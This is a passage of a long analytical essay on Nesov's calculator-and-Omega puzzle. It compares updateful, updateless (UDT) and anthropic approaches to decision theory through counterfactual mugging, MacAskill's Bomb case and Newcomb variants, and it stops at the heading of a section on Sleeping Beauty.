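When Omega visits one random world in each hundred, it asks one person whether Q is Even or Odd. The share of people asked who have a correct reading is then the same as the share of cases in which Omega asks on the correct side, and you can use your confidence in place of p without going wrong. (Some people respond to Nesov's rule by giving different weights to the number of copies of oneself that Omega asks, which is a separate proposal with its own difficulties.)

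### FAWS against Nesov

FAWS first said that, if Omega picks a world at random, there is a 99% chance that Q is Even and your choice affects 1% of worlds, and a 1% chance that Q is Odd and your choice affects 99%. Nesov replied that FAWS was using observational knowledge to reason about the counterfactual, which was the error he had written the post to examine. FAWS denied this, because you could replace "even" with "the same parity as the reading" and make the decision before looking at anything. Nesov asked whether that meant knowing that Q was Even without using the calculator. FAWS said no, because you can know in advance that the calculator in a randomly picked world is probably right without knowing what it will show.

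They then exchanged formulas for the expected score, with 100 points for a correct sheet. FAWS got 99 both for imposing the reading from the visited world and for not imposing it. Nesov agreed with the second figure but thought the first should be 50. FAWS was scoring the policy "write whatever the calculator showed where Omega appeared", which could mean writing "even" or "odd". Nesov was scoring "write 'even' on both sides", because in his problem Omega asks only where the display shows "even". Each figure is right for the policy it describes. FAWS had said earlier that if Omega came only to "even" worlds, there would be an equal chance of affecting 1% or 99% of them, which is enough to derive Nesov's answer of "odd".

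FAWS also objected to Nesov's method, saying that Nesov had fixed the reading as "even" in the statement of the problem and then declined to update on it. FAWS gave an example of how this can go wrong. An urn has either 90% red balls and 10% blue or the reverse, with equal probability. You draw a red ball and put it back. You may then draw again, gaining 1 point for red or losing 2 for blue. If you ignore the first draw, the second is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2, or −0.5, and you should refuse it. If you update on the first draw, the chance of red is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and the second draw is worth 0.46.

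Nesov replied that you have to draw a boundary around a thought experiment somewhere, or you would need to calculate over all possible thought experiments at once. He thought the error in his puzzle was instead updating away worlds that your choice controls.

FAWS is right about the urn, and its objection would also defeat Nesov's sum if Omega visited a world at random. Omega would then be 99 times as likely to turn up in an "even" world if Q is Even as if Q is Odd, so taking its arrival there as given would discard information about Q. Under Nesov's rule, however, Omega asks on the "even" side whatever Q's parity. Its asking there is therefore equally likely under either parity, as Grünwald and Halpern's condition requires, and Nesov loses nothing by taking the place of asking as given.

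### If nobody tells you the rule

Nesov advised treating an unstated rule as one more thing to be uncertain about. His example, an Omega that always appears when you see "even", is a definite rule, but the advice still holds. Another commenter said that you can't refuse to give a probability just because Omega hasn't explained its motives, and suggested imagining that it will shoot you unless you answer within ten seconds. Someone else replied that you would then have some probability distribution over the possible rules, and that the thought experiment is useful only if you make that distribution explicit.

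The same commenter gave equal probability to an Omega that always reports the opposite of your reading and one that reports an independent reading. After you see "even" and Omega reports "odd", the commenter estimated that your reading is still about 98.5% likely to be right. The correct figure is about 98%. It is this high because disagreement is much more likely if Omega always reports the opposite. Not knowing which rule Omega follows lowers your confidence by about one percentage point.

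You can do the same for the command. Suppose you have seen "even" and Omega has asked its question, and you think it might be following any of the three rules in the table above. If it visits a random world, the commands tie, so that possibility doesn't affect the comparison. If it asks only where the reading is right, commanding "even" gains 0.005 and commanding "odd" gains nothing. Under Nesov's rule, "even" gains 0.005 and "odd" gains 0.495. So "even" is the better command only if you thought beforehand that Omega was more than 98 times as likely to ask only where the reading is right as to follow Nesov's rule. Someone who has no idea why Omega is asking has little reason to favor the more helpful rule that strongly.

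A different spread of possibilities could favour "even", particularly one that gives a lot of weight to rules under which your command affects only one sheet, so wedrifid and the others were right to ask for the rule. But the conflict that interested Nesov remained after he supplied it. Coarsening at random is a condition on belief, and under his rule you are already correct to be 99% sure that Q is Even. You should be just as sure that Q is Even in the other branch, but "even" is still the command that leaves half the sheets wrong.

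## The view that what you know holds in every branch

MC_Escherichia objected to any calculation that gives weight to worlds where Q is Odd. MC_Escherichia argued that a formula is either even in every possible world or odd in every possible world, so you can't count worlds of both kinds as though both existed. After using the calculator, you are 99% sure which kind you live in.

AlexMennen reached a similar position from the wording of Omega's question. Omega asks what you want on the other sheet now that you have seen "even", not what you would write if you had seen "odd", so the question doesn't require you to ignore what you saw. Since the true answer is the same in both branches, your probabilities for it should be the same. FAWS also began with a fixed Q and a 99% chance that it was Even, but then counted sheets and got a tie.

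The case for commanding "even" can be set out like this:

1. Q is the same formula in both branches, so it has the same parity in both.
2. The reading "even" entitles you to be 99% sure that Q is Even.
3. So you can be 99% sure that Q is Even in the branch where the display shows "odd".
4. If Q is Even, "even" is the right answer on the sheet in that branch.
5. You should command the answer that you think is most likely to be right there.
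6. So you should command "even".

Nesov stipulated premise 1 himself, and premise 2 is correct under his rule for when Omega asks. Premises 3 and 4 are hard to dispute. His side rejects premise 5, which sounds obvious because it is true in an ordinary test, where you have one sheet to fill in whether Q is Even or Odd. Here your command reaches 99 times as many sheets if Q is Odd as it does if Q is Even, which is enough to cancel your confidence that Q is Even. People who use the prior calculation also refuse to use premise 2 to choose this command, though they accept it as a statement of what to believe.

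If you were certain that Q was Even, you could ignore the number of sheets, because the command would put the right answer on every sheet it reached. This argument works for certainty, but it may not hold at 99%.

Nesov replied to MC_Escherichia that considering worlds that may turn out to be impossible is a standard tool when you don't know which parity Q has. You do something similar whenever you make a decision, since you have to think through options you won't take. Someone else in the thread avoided impossible worlds by imagining 10,000 tests, each with a different formula. About 5,000 of the formulas are Even and 5,000 Odd, and the display shows "odd" for 50 of the Even ones and 4,950 of the Odd ones. All these tests can take place in one world. If you are disposed to command "even" every time, Omega will put the wrong answer on 4,950 of the 5,000 sheets where the display showed "odd".

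A defender of "even" can reply that Omega asked her about Q, not about thousands of other formulas. She has evidence about Q and sees no reason to treat it as a random member of a long series.

Part of the disagreement in the thread was about a different question. AlexMennen and an opponent eventually found that both had been trying to answer "What is the true answer?" Given the reading, "even" is 99% likely to be correct, so someone who thinks Omega is asking that question makes no mistake in answering "even".

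### Acting on what you know

Premise 5 is more persuasive if you say that you *know* Q is Even. Some philosophers hold that knowledge is what entitles a person to act. Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, start from how people criticise each other. In one example, Hannah follows a hunch about where a restaurant is and takes the wrong street, and Sarah tells her that she shouldn't have gone that way because she didn't know the restaurant was there. They propose that when the best option given p differs from the best option given not-p, you may treat p as a reason for acting if and only if you know that p.

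If you care about the other sheet, your command meets that condition, because "even" is best if Q is Even and "odd" is best if Q is Odd. Hawthorne and Stanley also favour a decision theory in which whatever you know has probability 1. If you know that Q is Even, the weighted posterior is then 0.01 for "even" and 0 for "odd". This breaks the tie, leaving only the prior calculation in favour of "odd".

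But the calculator probably doesn't give you knowledge by Hawthorne and Stanley's standard. They describe a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 first prize. Someone offers you a cent for your ticket, and you reason that you will lose, so a cent is better than nothing. They call this reasoning absurd and think the most natural explanation is that you don't know you will lose. Yet the odds that you will lose are 9,999 to 1, much higher than the 99 to 1 odds that Q is Even. A defender could reply that reading a display is more like seeing than like holding a lottery ticket, and people do say they know things from calculators. But it is harder to claim knowledge when you know the calculator makes a random error once in every hundred uses.

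If you don't know that Q is Even, you still know that it is 99% likely to be. Hawthorne and Stanley allow you to act on known probabilities, and they point out that a probability can justify different acts from the fact itself. If you think rain is very likely, you take an umbrella on your walk, but if you believe that it will rain, you cancel the walk. A known 99% chance that Q is Even is likewise an excellent reason to write "even" on your own sheet. Whether it is a reason to have "even" written on the other sheet depends on how you count the worlds your command affects.

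Other philosophers reject the knowledge requirement. Littlejohn (2009), in *Must We Act Only on What We Know?*, argues that you may sometimes act on a proposition you don't know, which might let you treat Q's being Even as a reason. Baumann (2012), in *Knowledge, Practical Reasoning and Action*, holds that expected utility matters more than knowledge in many cases, including those that defenders of the principle discuss. On that view, you still have to choose between the three calculations.

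In *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend the principle that if you know p, then p is warranted enough to justify you in doing anything, which would include commanding Omega. But the principle also implies that if your evidence that Q is Even is too weak to justify commanding "even", you don't know that Q is Even.

An earlier version of their view, which Hawthorne and Stanley discuss, gives a test. If you know p, your preferences between options should be the same as your preferences on the assumption that p is true. When you fill in your own sheet, you pass, because you prefer "even" with or without the assumption that Q is Even. When Omega asks about the other sheet, you pass again if you use the posterior alone. If you use the weighted posterior, you fail, because you are indifferent between the commands until you assume that Q is Even. So you could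 know that Q is Even while writing on your own sheet and stop knowing it when Omega speaks, with no change in your evidence. Hawthorne and Stanley think explanations of this kind are backwards, because in their view your lack of knowledge is what makes it irrational to act on p. In either case, you have to know which command is rational before you can apply the test, so you can't use the test to choose the command.

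It is also unclear whether anyone meant such principles to cover acts like this one. Besides the restaurant and the lottery, Hawthorne and Stanley's examples include a doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe and a sous-chef who takes a cake out of the oven without knowing whether it is done. In all of these, the consequences occur in the agent's own world. But your command to Omega takes effect only in worlds where you saw "odd", and in those worlds you would not have known that Q was Even.

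That alone doesn't disqualify your knowledge. A doctor who knows that a patient is allergic to penicillin can phone a hospital where nobody knows this, and the staff should follow her instructions. The defender of "even" thinks Omega is like the phone. The difference is that the doctor's call reaches one hospital whether or not she is right about the allergy. If it reached one hospital when she was right and 99 when she was wrong, being 99% sure would no longer be a good enough reason to call.

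### Paying for branches that aren't actual

A second argument for updateful choice is that once you have seen how things are, you have no reason to give anything up for the sake of how they might have been. This argument involves no claim about the right answer in the other branch.

Its usual target is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed as a rival to the causal and evidential theories. Under this theory, you treat your decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If a predictor has a model of you, the prediction depends on the same function, so you also consider the prediction's consequences. Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates the theory with a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. You can see $1,000 in one and a million in the other. Taking both boxes would get you all the money,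 but under functional decision theory you should leave the $1,000, because people who would take it almost never find the million there.

Leaving $1,000 behind when you are about to be a millionaire is a small sacrifice. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2019), makes the sacrifice far larger in a case called Bomb. You face two open boxes and must take one. The left box contains a live bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to predict your choice, and she put a bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted you would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note explaining that she predicted Right and put the bomb in the left box. You are the last person in the universe, you have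 a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

Causal and evidential decision theory both require you to pay the $100. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory requires you to take the left box and burn. If your decision function output "Left", the simulation would have output it too, so the box would be empty and you would save $100. He thinks this breaks a rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which any decision theory should obey. Under this rule, if you are certain of your situation and of what each act will bring, you should choose the act that brings the most utility.

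One commenter noticed that the case doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If she saw an empty left box, she took it, and the bomb in front of you means that the predictor has made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. Nothing you do on seeing a bomb could have affected a prediction about someone who saw none, so even a person who chooses by policy should pay the $100. The conflict arises only if the predictor considered what you would do on seeing the bomb. A later version of the case, in *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as "Commitment Theory"* (2026), makes this explicit.

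Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied to MacAskill in the comments. He argued that a decision problem should specify how agents are put into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do under the whole arrangement. Almost everyone who would take the left box on seeing a bomb never sees one, and keeps the $100. Almost everyone who would take the right box has to pay. If your life is worth $1,000,000 to you, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar, and the policy of taking Right costs $100. Left is the better policy unless you value your life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski compared someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and then says the bet looks irrational now that she knows the result.

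The comparison leaves out that the gambler has already lost her money and can't get it back, while the person looking at the bomb has lost nothing yet and can still walk away for $100. The tiny prior probability of the bomb situation shows why she would have wanted to be someone who takes the left box, but it doesn't give her a reason to care about that probability now that the situation has happened. Demski acknowledged that MacAskill had described the problem from the position of someone who already knows about the bomb, and that evaluating it by the prior in a sense changes the problem. MacAskill didn't find it compelling to judge a decision by how well the agent does in worlds she isn't in.

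The same difficulty came up when another commenter argued that even a selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to take the left box. The reply was that she had made no such commitment, so once her eyes were open and she had only her own survival to consider, taking the right box was rational.

MacAskill also offered an everyday example against judging by the prior. You used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but after tasting both you find you prefer hummus. He argued that maximising expected utility by your prior would mean choosing avocado. Demski's answer works here because a policy can assign a different sandwich to each result of the tasting. The best policy by the prior is to take whichever you turn out to prefer, just as the best policy in an ordinary test is to copy the reading.

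### Two reasons for saying "even"

Bomb gives less support to "even" than it might seem to. The person who takes the left box dies because she follows her policy, but commanding "odd" does you no harm, since your own sheet already has "even" on it and will keep it whatever you tell Omega. If you count only what happens in your own branch, both commands bring you the same mark, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't favor either one.

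So two people may both command "even" for different reasons. The first wants the other sheet to be right and thinks she knows the answer. The second doesn't care what happens in a branch that isn't actual, and says "even" because she believes it and sees no reason to say anything else.

You could tell the two people apart by having Omega deduct a fraction of a mark from a person's own sheet for commanding "even", but not for commanding "odd". The person who thinks she knows the answer believes that commanding "even" raises the chance of a correct sheet from 0.01 to 0.99, so she will accept a deduction of up to 0.98 of a mark. The indifferent person will switch to "odd" to save a thousandth of a mark. If the deduction is for "odd" instead, both will command "even" and lose nothing.

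Someone who goes by the prior calculation would pay for "odd". It adds 0.49 of a mark on average over both branches, and since she pays only when her display shows "even", which is half the time, she breaks even at a fee of 0.98. She and the person who thinks she knows the answer would therefore pay exactly the same price for opposite commands. (Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* has a fee of this sort built into it.)

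By the prior calculation, the person who cares about the other sheet and commands "even" has made a mistake. She wants correct answers in both branches, and her command makes them less likely. The indifferent person hasn't made that mistake, because she doesn't care whether the sheet in the other branch is correct.

Her indifference may be new, though. Before she typed in the formula, either branch could have turned out to be hers, and she would have wanted a correct sheet in both. If someone had offered her the envelope then, she would have put "odd" in it. She stopped caring about the other sheet when she saw "even", and she can say this is sensible because she now knows which sheet is hers. Someone who chooses by policy will ask why a reading that gives her evidence about Q should also change what she wants Omega to write.

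## The view that the best plan decides

A formal theory of choosing by policy already existed when Nesov set the calculator puzzle. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, that takes everything it remembers and perceives as input and outputs its decision. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, he posted this five months after Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* and didn't yet use the theory's current name, updateless decision theory (UDT).

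As S, you have a list of programs, each describing a way the world might work, and a measure of how good it would be for them to run in one way or another. Some of these programs call on S at some point, as a chess program calls on a routine that picks the next move. When you receive an input, you go through the outputs you could give. For each one, you estimate how all the programs would run if S gave that output for that input wherever it came up, including inside a predictor's model of you. You then give the output with the highest expected utility. The input tells you which question you are answering, but you don't use it to strike out worlds and scale up the rest, as you do when you conditionalize. (The estimates come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a placeholder for a theory of reasoning about such consequences that he didn't have.)

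The calculator puzzle fits this form. Where the display shows "even", the world program calls S with the input "even" and puts your answer on the sheet. Where it shows "odd", Omega calls S with the same input and puts your command on the sheet. Your response to "even" therefore matters in both columns of the table of joint cases. Weighting both columns by their prior probabilities repeats the prior calculation, so you command "odd".

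### Choosing a whole policy

Dai later found a fault in this version. Suppose Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. You are copy 1. If your choice means that copy 2 makes the same one, you get nothing either way. If it means that copy 2 makes the opposite one, you get $10 either way, so you may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so you both get nothing.

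His revision, UDT 1.1, evaluates complete policies instead of single outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both versions in symbols. The revised procedure has five steps:

1. List every policy f, meaning every map from the inputs you might receive to the outputs you might give.
2. For each f, estimate M(f, E), the probability that the world programs would run in the way E if you followed f.
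3. Calculate EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), where the sum covers every E and U(E) is the utility of E.
4. Find f*, the policy with the highest EU.
5. Look at your actual input X and do what f* prescribes for it, which is f*(X).

The first four steps don't use X, so, as McAllister remarks, you only need to do them once. The two copies now have four policies to compare. Two of these policies give different answers to "1" and "2" and earn $10. As long as the copies break ties in the same way, they both choose the same one of those two policies, look up their own numbers and give different answers.

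In the calculator puzzle, the original and revised versions give the same result. Omega ignores the answer of the person who sees "odd", so you don't need to coordinate your response to "even" with theirs.

### When the two methods agree

For problems like the scanner, you can write the expected utility of a policy more simply. Let P(w) be the prior probability of world w, and let U(w, f) be how well things go in w if your policy is f. Then EU(f) is the sum of P(w) × U(w, f) over all worlds. In most decisions, how well things go in a world depends only on what you do in that world, and so only on the act f(o) that your policy prescribes for what you observe there, o. You can then sort the worlds by observation:

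EU(f) = Σₒ P(o) × [Σ_w P(w | o) × U(w, f(o))]

The part in square brackets is the posterior expected utility of doing f(o) after observing o. Each act in the policy appears in only one bracket, so you can choose it independently of the others. Multiplying the bracket by P(o) doesn't change which act makes it largest, if P(o) isn't zero. Therefore, for every observation you might make, the policy that is best by the prior prescribes the act that is best by the posterior.

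Dai gives an example of this. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. You draw them one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw you state the probability that the next ball is red. A logarithmic rule scores your predictions. What you state after a given series of draws affects only the score for the next ball, so the sum splits as above. The best policy is to state the proportion of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 if the first ball was red and 3/8 if the first two were. You would get the same numbers by conditionalizing, although S has not updated on anything.

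In the calculator puzzle, your response to "even" has two parts, the answer a that you write on your own sheet and the command c that you give Omega. With a correct sheet worth 1, the expected utility is:

P("even") × P(a is correct | "even") + P("odd") × P(c is correct | "odd")

The command is part of your response to "even", but it appears in the term for "odd". The condition for agreement therefore fails. The sum still separates into a part for a and a part for c, but the posterior you need for c is the one you would have had after seeing "odd", which gives Odd a probability of 0.99. So the prior calculation does rely on a posterior, though it belongs to the person looking at the other display. (The two methods can still happen to agree when the condition fails, as they do if you were 99.9% sure beforehand that Q was Even.)

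### Two cases with a price

You lose nothing in your own branch by commanding "odd". But in *Counterfactual Mugging*, following the best policy costs you $100. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, you know that paying will only make you $100 poorer. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* calls causal and evidential decision theory dynamically inconsistent here, because someone who follows either will refuse when Omega asks, but before the toss would have seen the value of agreeing to pay. Nesov also ruled out some easier reasons for paying. You will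 never meet Omega again, so you can't gain a reputation by paying. You also can't tell yourself that a parallel you is collecting the $10,000, because he stipulated that the coin lands tails in almost every quantum branch.

In the mugging, there is no dispute about what you know. You are certain that the coin landed tails in your branch and heads in the other, so you aren't tempted to treat your observation as a fact about both. In the calculator puzzle, the parity of Q is the same in both branches, so your 99% confidence seems to apply to the other sheet too. The mugging therefore tests only whether you will give something up for a branch you know isn't actual, while the calculator puzzle tests whether you will use what you have learned to choose for the other branch.

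Demski and Garrabrant's card game also has a cost. Alice has four policies, if you leave out those that involve chance.

| With a High card | With a Low card | Alice's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | Hide | 25 cents |
| Hide | Show | 50 cents |
| Show | Hide | 50 cents |
| Show | Show | 50 cents |

The cost to Alice of hiding a Low card depends on what she would do with a High one. If she would show the High card, Bob takes her silence to mean Low, so hiding the Low card costs her nothing. If she would hide both, hiding the Low card costs her 25 cents. She has to compare whole policies, like the two numbered copies, because her expected loss can't be split into a separate part for each card. With the scanner, you can work out the best command without considering any other part of your policy.

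You can compare the three cases by asking how much a person would have to care about the other branch to follow the best policy. Suppose she accepts the prior calculation of what happens there, but gives a gain there only a fraction w of the weight she gives a gain in her own branch. The two branches are equally probable in all three cases, so she should follow the policy if w times the gain is greater than her loss in her own branch.

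| Case | Cost in her own branch | Gain in the other branch | Smallest w that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command the opposite of the reading | nothing | 0.98 of a mark | anything above 0 |
| Pay Omega in the mugging | $100 | $10,000 | 1/100 |
| Hide a Low card | 25 cents | 75 cents | 1/3 |

Someone who cares only slightly about the other branch can therefore command "odd" and refuse to pay Omega without contradiction. Objections to the mugging based on losing the $100 don't apply to the scanner.

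### The argument for choosing policies

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use a blackmail story to make the case for policies. A wealthy trading program faces an honest researcher who has its source code and can predict what it will do. He has a virus that, once released, will crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is quite sure that the program will pay. After the release, paying saves the program at least $50 million, so a program that chooses by the posterior pays. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. If the program's policy is to refuse, he never releases it.

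They grant that the two methods often give the same result, but argue that the agent that selects policies does better when the results differ. This is because, they argue, it can always adopt the policy of acting as if it had conditioned on its observations, while an agent that conditions can't always act as if it had selected a policy. They trace the idea of choosing policies to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994, and note a similar proposal by Christopher Meacham in 2010.

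The argument is sound if "does better" means "has higher expected utility under the prior", because the best policy was chosen by that measure. But updateful choosers reject that measure for someone who has already made an observation. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers often claim one decision theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He proposes imagining a population in which everyone follows the theory and measuring how they fare. If a thousand people face the mugging, and heads and tails come up equally often, those who would pay average $4,950 and those who would refuse average nothing. A woman who has just seen tails can accept these figures and still ask why the average should decide what she does with her $100. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, takes this view of the Newcomb problem with transparent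 boxes. He says that most people who choose rationally there end up with far less money than those who don't.

But choosing a policy isn't enough to get "odd". MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw decision problems as networks of causes in which an agent's decision rule and the decision it produces are separate points, and the prediction depends on the rule. They conclude that to act as you would have wanted to commit yourself to act, you have to both choose the rule instead of the decision and stop conditioning on what you have observed. They therefore prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

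You can see why by making only one of the changes. Suppose Alice compares all four of her policies but gives Low a probability of 1, because she has seen the card. Hiding both cards then costs her 25 cents and every other policy costs her nothing, so she rejects the policy that was best before the draw. In the mugging, every policy that pays on tails likewise loses $100. With the calculator, if you give the "odd" branch a probability of zero, both commands score the same. If you instead stop conditioning but choose a single answer rather than a policy, writing "even" and writing "odd" in an ordinary test are each worth 0.5, and the calculator doesn't help you.

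MacDermott and colleagues treat this as a separate question from whether an act's consequences are causal, evidential or, as in functional decision theory, logical. Each of these theories has an updateful and an updateless version. An updateless causal decision theorist still defects against her exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma, because she thinks she can't affect what the copy does. But she can command "odd", since Omega bases its prediction on her rule. So she can disagree with the evidential theorist about Newcomb's problem and still agree about the calculator.

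### Why follow a plan you never made?

In the mugging, you first hear about the deal after the coin has landed, so you had no chance to commit to it. It isn't obvious why you should do what you would have agreed to if someone had asked you earlier.

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* argued for paying by imagining that the coin had come up heads, and that Omega apologised and explained that you wouldn't get $10,000 because its simulation of you had refused to pay. You would then wish you were someone who pays, and to be that person you have to pay when asked. Another commenter replied that the coin has in fact landed tails, and that nothing you do now gives you an even chance of $10,000.

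Someone in the thread offered a more realistic version. A company is selling the last two of a hundred lottery tickets at your door for $100 each, and one of the two will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbor buys one for you and asks for his $100 back after it loses. Most people would probably pay him. But other readers pointed out that you have a friendship with him to keep up, and that he didn't make your winnings depend on whether you would have repaid him for a losing ticket. He has also spent money on your behalf. The friendship and the money he spent are ordinary reasons to pay him that don't apply to Omega.

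The objection is weaker if somebody designed the agent. One reader of *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggested that a program should do whatever its creator would have wanted it to do. A programmer who expects her program to meet Omega has a good reason to make it pay, and the plan is then hers, but a person taking a test has no programmer to make such a plan.

*Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as "Commitment Theory"*, a recent post, proposes making the plan now. Everyone agrees that committing yourself in advance would be useful in cases like blackmail, so you could make one general commitment, before you meet anyone like Omega, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to. When Omega asks for $100, you pay out of loyalty to your past self, without having to claim that paying is rational in itself. The post compares this to deciding at night to get up early.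 The writer thinks the common LessWrong view, that such acts are rational, is closer to correct, but offers the commitment as a way for people who find that view absurd to reach the same choices.

This works for a person who makes the commitment before Omega arrives. It gives no reason to someone who first hears about Omega while holding her $100, because she never made the promise, even though she would have done well to make it. With the calculator, though, she loses nothing by following the plan she never made, so she doesn't need much of a reason.

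You can also make the mugging symmetrical. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay end up $9,900 richer whether it lands heads or tails, and people who always refuse get nothing. The plan of always paying therefore benefits you in the branch you are in, not only in another one. But an evidential decision theorist can pay in this version and still update on how the coin landed. If she expects that she would choose the same way on either side, paying now is evidence that she would have paid on the other, and so that she will get the $10,000. The case makes choosing by policy look good, but it doesn't show that she needs to choose that way.

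### Which prior?

Another reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* objected to using an old prior when you have a better-informed posterior. It is also unclear which old prior to use, since you have had many different credences in your life and other people have had different ones.

The 0.5 in the mugging seems easy to explain. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) attributes it to Omega telling you that it tossed a fair coin, which could have gone either way before it landed. The parity of Q was never open in that sense. The 0.5 in the calculator puzzle only describes your ignorance before you used the calculator, and someone who had already worked out Q would start from a different probability.

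How far back you go does not always matter. Suppose you also typed Q into the same calculator yesterday and it showed "even", which raised your credence that Q is Even from 50% to 99%. Today it shows "even" again, and Omega asks about the branch in which yesterday's reading was the same but today's was "odd". Starting from this morning's credence, the weights are 0.99 × 0.01 for commanding "even" and 0.01 × 0.99 for commanding "odd". Starting from the older credence, they are 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.01 and 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99. Both calculations give a tie. Your command affects only worlds in which yesterday's reading was "even", so updating on that reading multiplies their probabilities by the same number and doesn't change the comparison.

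You can therefore update on anything that is true in every branch your command affects, starting from the prior you had when those branches separated. If Omega applies your command in every world where today's display shows "odd", whatever yesterday's showed, then you can no longer update on yesterday's reading. Your prior goes back to 50%, and "odd" is favored by 99 to 1.

You could also try to do without a prior for Q. If you write "even" on your own sheet and command "odd", the sheet is correct 99% of the time whether Q is Even or Odd. If you command "even", it is always correct if Q is Even and always wrong if Q is Odd. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) keeps a set of candidate probability distributions instead of one, and scores each policy by its worst expected result across the set. By that standard,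 commanding "odd" scores 0.99 and commanding "even" scores 0. With a prior, you would prefer "even" only if you had been more than 99% sure that Q was Even before you used the calculator. So someone with no firm opinion about Q can command "odd" without worrying much about her exact prior.

The prior also has to cover which predictors you might meet. In the mugging thread, a commenter invented No-mega, who is as honest as Omega but gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If you meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Someone replied that once you meet Omega, you know which predictor it is. But anyone who updates on meeting Omega needs a reason not to update on the coin as well. Another commenter argued that you should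 allow for a reversed No-mega, who rewards people who would have paid. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out, and paying is the better policy again. In the calculator case, Nesov's rule specifies when Omega appears and what it does, so the problem doesn't arise unless you doubt the rule.

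## The view that updating needs an anthropic correction

In the thread on Nesov's puzzle, Will Sawin argued that being asked for a command is evidence that the display really shows "odd", because your command matters only if it does. This could be true even though you see "even". In the branch where the display shows "odd", Omega has to work out what you would have commanded, and it could do that by running a copy of you that has your memories and experience, seems to see "even", and hears the same question. If Omega works this way, you can't tell by looking whether you are the person at the desk or the copy.

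Supporters of this view want to keep the ordinary rule of updating on everything you observe and still arrive at "odd". They think someone who commands "even" has updated on the reading but has not considered where she might be or which copy she is. Anthropic updating means changing your probabilities to account for those possibilities.

### Four places you could be

Suppose Omega runs one copy when the display shows "odd" and none when it shows "even". Anyone who seems to see "even" and hears the question is in one of four places.

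| Who you are | Parity of Q | What the real display shows | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person taking the test | Even | "even" | 0.495 |
| The person taking the test | Odd | "even" | 0.005 |
| Omega's copy | Odd | "odd" | 0.495 |
| Omega's copy | Even | "odd" | 0.005 |

The weights are the four cells of the table of joint cases. Every world contains exactly one agent with this experience, so no cell is ruled out and the weights already add up to 1. The two cells where Q is Even have a total weight of 0.5. Seeing "even" and being asked the question therefore leave you as unsure about Q as you were before you used the calculator.

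Your command doesn't reach any sheet in your world if you are the person taking the test, but Omega writes it down if you are the copy. The copy's two places have a total weight of 0.5, and Q is Odd in 0.495 of that, or 99%, so you should command "odd". The answer you write on your own sheet counts only if you are the person taking the test. In that case Q is 99% likely to be Even, so you should write "even".

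The best policy prescribes the same two acts, and the products match those in the prior calculation. But you have reached them by updating on all your evidence and asking what each act would bring about. You also don't have to care about a branch that isn't actual, since for all you know the branch with "odd" on the display is the actual one.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that the same move works in Newcomb's problem. (CDT is causal decision theory, and "ex ante" means beforehand.) If you think you are equally likely to be the person facing the boxes or a simulation that the predictor is running, taking one box gains you $499,500 on average, because it loses $1,000 if you are the person and gains $1,000,000 if you are the simulation. Even a causal decision theorist should then take one box.

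Omega is supposed to be trustworthy, but under this proposal it lets the copy believe she is looking at a display that shows "even", when the only real display shows "odd". Nesov also stipulated that your display shows "even". If you take him at his word, you know that you are the person at the desk and that nothing in your own world depends on your command. The proposal works only if the stipulation covers what you seem to see and leaves open what is actually in front of you.

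The correction also makes your belief about Q depend on how many copies Omega runs. If Omega runs ten copies instead of one, and you count each as a place you might be, the weights for the copies grow to 4.95 and 0.05. Your credence in Even then falls to 0.545 ÷ 5.5, or about 10%, even though a calculator you trust seems to read "even". People disagree about whether you should count the copies this way, and they usually discuss the question with a simpler example.

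### Sleeping Beauty

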